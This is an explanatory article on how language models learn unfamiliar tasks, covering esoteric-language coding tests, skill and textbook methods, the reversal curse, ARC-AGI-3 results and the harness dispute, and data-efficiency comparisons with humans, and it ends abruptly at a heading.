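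*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five rare and deliberately awkward programming languages. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them by one. The program `[->+<]` adds the number in one cell to the next cell. It subtracts 1, moves right, adds 1 and moves back, repeating these steps until the first cell reaches zero.

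The test has 80 problems, and the best models solve all of them in Python. For the five rare languages, the prompt included the documentation. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in these languages, 11.2% in Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid. The model could see the results of running its program and revise the program up to five times. All nine problems it solved were among the 20 easiest, and no model solved any of the other 60 in any of the rare languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by less than one point.

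The type of error GPT-5.4 made depended on how rare the language was. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it mostly wrote programs that ran but gave the wrong output. In the three rarer languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts broke the language's rules and never ran. On the EsoLang-Bench website, however, 93.4% of errors in Befunge-98 occurred while the program was running, so the pattern may depend on the model or the set-up.

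The Python scores show that the problems themselves are easy for these models. But even simple programs are laborious to write in these languages, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity. Scores from programmers who were new to the languages would help to separate these two causes of difficulty.

Better tools changed the results greatly. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents on four of the languages and let them edit files and run programs. The best and worst agents were 88.4 points apart, so the best must have scored at least 88%. The two strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote and debugged Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing that code directly. The generated code still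 had to follow the rules of the new language, but the high scores partly reflect skill in Python.

### Tutorial videos and written skills

Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, built a system that turns chess videos into a textbook for a model. They collected 72 videos about 12 openings and used 48 of them for learning. The system works in three steps:

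1. It writes questions about the videos and keeps those that a model can't answer without help.
2. It tests the model on these questions with a draft of the textbook, rewrites the chapters that failed to help, and keeps a revision only if the score rises.
3. When a new question comes, the model reads the table of contents and chooses up to three chapters.

The researchers then asked 110 multiple-choice questions based on the other 24 videos. The table compares the textbook with an ordinary search of the video transcripts.

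| Model | No material | Search of transcripts | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.3% | 37.3% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.8% | 35.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 49.1% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.3% | 41.8% | 54.5% |

The transcripts hardly helped, so a model needs more than access to the teacher's words. In a separate test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a textbook made from transcripts alone led to a score of 62.1%, and also using frames from the videos raised it to 71.8%.

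The textbook also improved play, though less clearly. GPT-5.2 with the textbook played against a copy without it, and a chess program evaluated the positions. The model with the textbook was ahead in 69% of games after three moves and 62.5% after five.

The comparison with people is very small. The researchers answered the questions themselves after watching 12, 24, 36 and 48 videos. They say the result isn't representative. They scored higher than the system and often needed only one good video to understand an opening. But they had built the test, and answering the same questions in several sessions would have given them practice.

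Another way to teach a model is to give it instructions based on earlier attempts at a task. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tests a product that does this, made by the researchers' own company, Zep AI. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted office and customer-service tasks, and the product turned its successful attempts into written procedures, called skills. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised their success rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

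Most of this gain came from tasks that Opus had already solved. In a banking test, the weaker models gained 17.0 points on tasks that Opus had solved every time. On tasks it had never solved, they gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The skills therefore mainly passed on known solutions.

A simulation of household tasks is a better test of transfer, because the test rooms were new. Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned from written skills based on its own earlier runs. Its prompt also contained one worked example. When every task came with the same example, usually of a different type of task, the skills raised the model's score from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the example matched the type of task, the model scored 74.6% without the skills and 82.8% with them. One relevant example therefore raised the score nearly as much as the skills did.

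### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

Developers can also train the model further on the new material, which is called fine-tuning. This changes the weights, so the model keeps what it learns, but it may not be able to use that knowledge flexibly.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models then failed to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The researchers named this the reversal curse, meaning that a model trained on "A is B" may fail at "B is A". They found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

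Reversing such a fact is a one-step deduction, and models can usually do it when the fact is in the prompt. The difference probably arises because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does little to make A more probable after B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find it from either name.

In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared giving models invented information in a prompt with fine-tuning them on the same information. Overall, models generalized better from the prompt, both to reversed facts and to simple deductions. Fine-tuned models could reverse some facts when those facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added those inferences to the training data.

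These results make it harder to say how well models learn in general, because a model may be able to reason with a new fact presented in a conversation but reason badly with the same fact after training on it.

### Keeping what was learned

A model holds what it learns from a prompt only in the numbers it calculates for each token. These numbers don't change its weights, so it starts the next conversation without what it learned.

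The simplest remedy is to save the material as text and show it to the model again, as with the chess textbook and Zep's skills. But the model then has to find the right part each time. In the chess study, the three chapters it chose included one on the right opening only half the time. With the full textbook, the score fell from 71.8% to 66.4% when the model read five chapters instead of three.

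Models can also save their own methods as programs. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) let models store sequences of actions that had worked and run them again on similar tasks. With these saved sequences, GPT-5.2 completed 114 of 126 tasks instead of 109 and used 79% fewer tokens.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, trained a model to retain in its weights what it had learned from attempts recorded in its prompt. The model first attempted each task several times, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. It then reviewed the record and, with hindsight, wrote what it would do at each point. Finally, the researchers trained a copy of the model to make those decisions without the earlier attempts in its prompt.

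| Method | 749 software tasks solved | Average score in six text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the decisions made with hindsight | 51.4% | 43.8 |

On the software tasks, experience in the prompt raised the model's score by 71.1 points. After training on the decisions made with hindsight, the model kept 46.1 of those points (65%) without the experience in its prompt. In the text adventures, it kept 93% of the gain. After ordinary fine-tuning, it kept almost none of the gain, probably because this method trains the model to repeat what it did, including its mistakes.

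The method also needed fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, which reached only 17.7% on the software tasks with 9.6 times as many. The gains can build up when the process is repeated. In the text adventures, Gou and colleagues ran it five times, clearing the prompt after each round, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after a total of 20 attempts per game.

But these are scores on tasks the model had already practised. On 494 new software tasks, its success rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The model had kept much of what it learned about particular tasks but become only slightly better at software work in general.

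## Learning by acting: ARC-AGI-3

In most of the tests above, someone who already knew the task supplied the model's material. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. In less than six months, the best score rose from below 1% to 62.7%, or to 99.9% when the model ran with memory features that its developer had designed for it.

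### The games

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. In the game cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to copy a small picture in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player any of this. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

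The games contain no letters, digits or conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of language and culture gives no advantage. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

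Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, to argue that scores on those games aren't a valid measure of progress.

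### Tests on people

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt of up to 30 minutes. Half of the attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved.

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people who played it completed every level. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true because of how the games were selected, as it was for ARC-AGI-2. A typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the easier, public games. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a low human score, but nobody else seems to have published an average.

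### How the scoring works

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

ARC Prize scores a model by squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions, so that a model gets little credit for winning by trying everything. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needs 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, the last two would score 50% and 10%.

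The paper's 1% example can't occur on the official leaderboard because ARC Prize, to save money, stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the example needs 100 actions, so it would have to stop after 50 and would score zero. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)² = 4%. ARC Prize considers the lost credit negligible, but the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on the second level also loses its chance at all the later ones, which count for more.

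In a game with five levels, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, scores 25% × 6/15 = 10% for the game. A model that takes fewer actions than the baseline on a level can score more than 100% for that level, up to 115% according to the paper, although its formula would allow 132%. The extra credit can make up for slower levels, but the score for a game is capped at 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

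Sources describe the human baseline differently. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the paper uses the "upper-median" player among those who completed the level, for example the third of four or five. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, calls it the median. The last two descriptions are nearly the same, but the launch rule was stricter. Suppose five people completed a level in 40, 50, 70, 90 and 120 actions. A model that took 70 actions would score (50/70)² = 51% against the second-best player under the launch rule, and 100% against the median player under the later rule.

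The baseline median for a level leaves out people who failed it, so on the last levels the "median" player is one of the better ones, which makes the baseline harder to beat. But people earned money for each game they solved in a limited time, which gave them a reason to save minutes rather than actions. Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a model can write thousands of tokens before a move without lowering it. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a model needs, but not how much it computes.

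### The first scores

At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest among the large commercial models, with 0.37%. In the April revision, it scored 0.40% and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%, twice its launch score. The easier baseline may explain that increase, but it can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else must have changed too.

Simpler programs had done better in a trial competition in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up kept a map of the positions it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both mostly explored in the hope of finding a winning combination. Their scores aren't comparable with scores on the full test, which uses other games. But they show that a program can make some progress without working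 out the rules.

### Errors in 160 early runs

ARC Prize records every run, and the recordings show more about the failures than a score does. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, May 2026) examines 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5's score had cost around $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It found three kinds of error.

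**The most common error was noticing an effect without working out the rule.** In cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined these observations into a plan to turn the bucket the right way, dip it and copy the picture.

**Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** The models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others, then wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

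A model can win a level without learning from it. In ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the second level, where it needed to match shapes and push them, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, it identified the mirroring but then went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

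ARC Prize doesn't report how often each of these errors occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its official runs, so its explanations come from separate runs in which the set-up encouraged it to describe its thinking. Some of the errors may also have had causes outside the models.

### The dispute about the harness

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a record at the time. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers found two causes in ARC Prize's harness.

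First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but it had to work out the game again before each move. Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation can hold only about 42 grids. Games can take hundreds of actions, so by a later level the model may no longer see any of the moves from which it learned the rules.

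OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Some reports of this result compare scores from different sets of games. The official 7.8% is for the semi-private games, which are harder than the games on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, so the two settings didn't raise its score from 7.8% to 38.3%. Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% that month was also on the semi-private games, so the 38.3% doesn't establish OpenAI's claim, reported in the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that its model was ahead. If the settings also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games,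 it would reach about 22%.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness to give every model the same conditions and to measure the model, not the software built around it. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tried these on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so this example looks more like partial success on unseen games.

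Keeping a model's reasoning is different from supplying it with a strategy, and Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own memory features.

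The Provider Adapter harness is fairer in one important respect for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. It also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, which is a useful ability but different from learning the rules of a game.

The dispute also affects the analysis of the 160 runs. A model whose reasoning disappears after each move could easily drop a correct theory or start over with a list of familiar games, as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's report includes a score of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 but no new run of that model, so it is unclear how many of its errors came from the harness. Lost memory wouldn't explain why Opus failed to connect two observations it made within its first six steps.

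### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, while Anthropic's other leading models scored around 20%. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as humans. The Decoder reports that the model translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections on its own. ARC Prize attributed the higher score to stronger logical reasoning.

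ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on 3 September 2026. The table shows the model's score on the 55 semi-private games and the cost of the whole run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, for each amount of reasoning the testers requested.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
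| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With its own memory features, Astra solved nearly everything at every effort setting. One game is worth 1.8 points, so the scores in that column differ by less than two games. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness, but oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason in private does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

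The rise from Opus 5's 30.2% to Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the better measure of progress between models, while Astra's 99.9% better reflects what it can do. Both results contradict the view that a language model can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, unless the games were more familiar than ARC Prize intended.

#### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, the median successful player, on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected that models would still need more actions than people even after they became able to win.

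ARC Prize now thinks efficiency is closer to all or nothing. A brute-force search program still needs many more actions than a person, but a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has understood how a game works. This is consistent with the earlier errors, since a model can press keys indefinitely in cd82 if it doesn't understand the game but needs only a few moves if it does.

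The result is strong evidence against the weak claim about learning new tasks, at least where "more" means more actions. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did. It had more time to think per move, in that the scoring rules don't penalize reasoning, and people might have used fewer actions if they had had a reason to save them. But people could hardly have halved their actions on nearly every level just by being more careful, because they used many of those actions to find out the rules.

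#### Notes and tools

Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. For each game it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and the steps still to come. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two mechanisms that it identified by their colour numbers, 8 and 10. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise or compact. The early runs lacked notes like these, and in them models saw that a key had an effect but didn't turn this into a general rule.

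ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness (unrelated to the Prolog test ProLong) in which it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the grid. The fourth program let Astra test a theory that seemed to work, which Opus had failed to do in ka59. People had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad in their sessions, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

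#### The cost

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it, so the model cost roughly 20 times as much as a successful attempt by a person. The difference per solved game is smaller, since people were also paid for attempts that failed.

ARC Prize also calculates what a person costs in electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours over a 90-minute session, which costs 0.6 cents. Astra's price is far higher partly because it also has to cover computers and staff. The payments to participants are a better comparison for deciding whom to hire, while a theory of efficient learning would be better served by comparing electricity use, which would require OpenAI to publish Astra's figure.

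### What the result leaves open

Action efficiency doesn't account for what Astra learned in training. Under Chollet's formula, practice on similar games would count as experience and lower the credit Astra deserves. ARC Prize suspects that models had such practice for the earlier ARC tests. It says a developer could provide it by having a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, for up to millions of puzzles.

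The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3, whose format has been public since 2025. Practice with similar games helps less than before because the hidden games have different mechanics, and ARC Prize calls Astra's results progress towards generalization. But the published results don't show how much of this practice Astra had. There is also a small risk that the semi-private games have leaked, as with the earlier tests.

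The competition on the fully private games avoids the second problem and reduces the first, because entrants must publish their solutions. ARC Prize awarded the first interim prizes for entries up to 30 June 2026. The winner, a system called The Duck from the company Tufa Labs, uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally. The system represents the game as variables in a Python session, where the model repeatedly writes code, takes an action and looks at the result. Tufa Labs found that the system improved with better base models but got worse when given hand-made tools. The entries in second and third place showed a small Gemma model pictures of the grid and asked it for the next move. The third-placed entry could also compare several possible moves, but its best run had this feature switched off.

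These teams' experience supports ARC Prize's original view that elaborate harnesses are a poor substitute for a capable model. The first eligible entry to score 100% wins a grand prize of $700,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Submissions were due on 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. Much ordinary work has none of these properties. An employee who misjudges what a client wants may not find out for months, and the work may have no definite goal. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search,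 Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) already refers to a test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4, but ARC Prize's September announcement gives neither a name nor a date for a successor.

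## Comparing the training data of models and people

GPT-6 Astra learned most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than people needed, but only after training on a huge amount of data. A leading model trains on tens of thousands of times more text than a person reads and hears while growing up. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from worse learning, because that depends on what one counts as a person's data and which abilities one compares.

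### Counting words and tokens

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour on average. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens and says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times what an 18-year-old has encountered, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times. Patel describes the difference as close to a million-fold, but that would take about 200 trillion tokens.

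The estimates for both models and children are rough. The companies with the strongest models rarely say how much text they use. Among open models, Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, which gives ratios of roughly 70,000 and 170,000. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so counting tokens for both models and children lowers these ratios by about a quarter. Recordings of families suggest a lower figure for children, only tens of millions of words by age 12, which would make the ratios several times larger. None of these corrections brings the ratio close to 1.

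A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure training sample efficiency, because models and 18-year-olds have different abilities. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer a range of questions about law, medicine and programming that no single person could, and it used some of the extra text to learn these things.

### Evolution, the senses and earlier experience

One objection to the comparison is that evolution has already given people the equivalent of pre-training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion letters need only two bits each, which makes 0.75 gigabytes in total. He guesses that the leading models have 5 trillion parameters, which would take up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it could store less than a six-thousandth of that.

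Evolution therefore can't have supplied the brain with anything like a trained model's weights. It could still have supplied a very good learning method, since the code for one can be tiny compared with the weights it produces. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for learning, while the brain forms its connections during life. But this would explain the gap without removing it, because critics say models lack exactly this kind of better learning method.

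Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens and a model 10 trillion, the ratio falls to 100. If the person takes in 10 billion and the model 100 trillion, it is 10,000.

A child may receive more data than a model, measured in bits. In 2024 Yann LeCun calculated that the two optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, or more than a million gigabytes in the first four years of life, which is 57 times the size of a text of 10 trillion tokens. A more careful estimate, based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas, gives a much lower rate, but the total by age 12 is still about 300,000 gigabytes, nearly four times the size of a text of 40 trillion tokens.

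Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This is a strong reply to the argument that counts bits of sensory data, because vision supplies nearly all of those bits and people blind from birth still learn to reason and speak. Their example doesn't show that a person could learn from text alone, since blind people still touch things, move around and adjust their actions to get the effects they want. Patel also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million words. This is doubtful, because sign languages are full languages and a child in a signing family may see as much language as a hearing child hears. A comparison that counts people's sensory data should also count the images and video that many models train on.

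Driving is a favourite example in these arguments. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting 16 years of earlier experience, this is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system, or 333 million hours at an assumed 30 miles an hour. That is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours, which is within Patel's range. Counting earlier experience makes a large difference, since Tesla's total is more than 16 million times the 20 hours of lessons alone. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which is only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These figures are upper limits on what the companies needed,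 since they don't necessarily train on every mile.

### The argument that most of the gap is an illusion

Some people go further and argue that nearly all of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. They reason that a system that already represents the world as objects, causes and intentions may need only a few examples to learn something new, while one that has to build those representations at the same time needs a great deal of data even for a simple task.

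Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. They removed familiar visual cues from a simple platform game. In some versions, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects such as ladders and monsters. In others, a patterned background hid the surfaces that a player could stand on, or the whole game was turned on its side. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, the time people needed to finish the game rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. A learning program without this prior knowledge was mostly unaffected.

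The experiment is good evidence that people learn games quickly partly because they already know what ladders and monsters are. It doesn't show whether that knowledge came from evolution or experience. It also doesn't show that people without that knowledge would learn as slowly as programs, because the players still had their basic vision and their understanding of space and cause. Removing the cues slowed them by a factor of about ten, which is far smaller than the ratios for text.

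Some programs already learn from little experience by building a model of their surroundings and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2 learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its median score was 29% above the human one. It beat people on 15 of 26 games, but did badly on several that require long exploration for rare rewards. Such a program plays far more in simulation than in the real game, which is useful when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. The comparison with people is less convincing, because someone who rehearses a game in their head also uses up time they could spend learning something else.

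Companies have also had little reason to train models on less data. Internet text was plentiful, so adding new text was usually cheaper than learning more from each page. On this view, the remaining gap between models and people comes from a few missing techniques, such as learned models of the world and better ways to keep learning after training. Most of these techniques would use more computation to reduce the data needed.

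Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects people to find much better learning algorithms, agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with all of Waymo's data, since the teenager also has a lifetime of experience. But he points out that nobody can take a known, general learning algorithm, train it for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if this were possible, someone would have done it already, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

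The answer to Byrnes is that such a system might be too big for a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, whereas a brain has more than 100 trillion connections. The person making this argument gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Those two years would be less total experience than a teenager has, but hundreds of times more driving. The enlarged system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

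Byrnes has the stronger argument about present systems. The 60% figure is a guess about an experiment that nobody has done, and the person who made it concedes that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. But cost could also explain why nobody has built such a system, so its absence doesn't show that the missing ideas are radically new.

### What larger models could save

People may need less training data than models partly because the brain is larger, since larger models generally need less data to reach the same result. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of leading models, which Patel says have 5 trillion parameters.

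The formula most often used to estimate the effect comes from the Chinchilla experiments, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers fitted *A*, *B*, α and β to the results of more than 400 training runs.

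Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is about 6*ND*, and divides it between parameters and data in the best way. The saving from unlimited parameters follows in four steps:

1. At the best division, moving a little computation from data to parameters makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also derives. The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term.
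2. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the sum of the two terms, is (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β.
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. A model trained on *D*′ tokens then has an avoidable loss of *B*/*D*′^β.
4. For both models to have the same loss, *D*/*D*′ must equal (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a ninth of the data. Patel gets roughly the same result, a factor of about 10. Making a model 20 times larger, to match the brain, would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about 4.5.

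The published exponents had some errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded its exponents too much. The new fit implies an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train the Chinchilla model, while the original fit implied about 70. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of text and assumed that the two exponents were equal.

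The formula adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that the two interact, and that the formula makes its largest errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. The paper raises the sum of the two terms to a power *k*, which predicts such cases better. The same derivation works for the new formula, because *k* cancels out. The table shows the saving for each pair of exponents.

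| Fit | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla formula, first data set | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
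| The same formula, second data set | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, first data set | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| The same formula, second data set | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The exact saving is uncertain, and infinite size is far beyond anything researchers have tested. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show that two curves can fit artificial data almost equally well but differ by a factor of 75 in the computation they predict for reaching the same loss, at 300 times the largest tested scale. But for size alone to give a 50,000-fold saving, the two exponents, if equal, would have to be about 0.064, and every exponent in the table is at least 0.24. If the formula is even roughly right, more parameters can't close most of the gap.

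### What the formula leaves out

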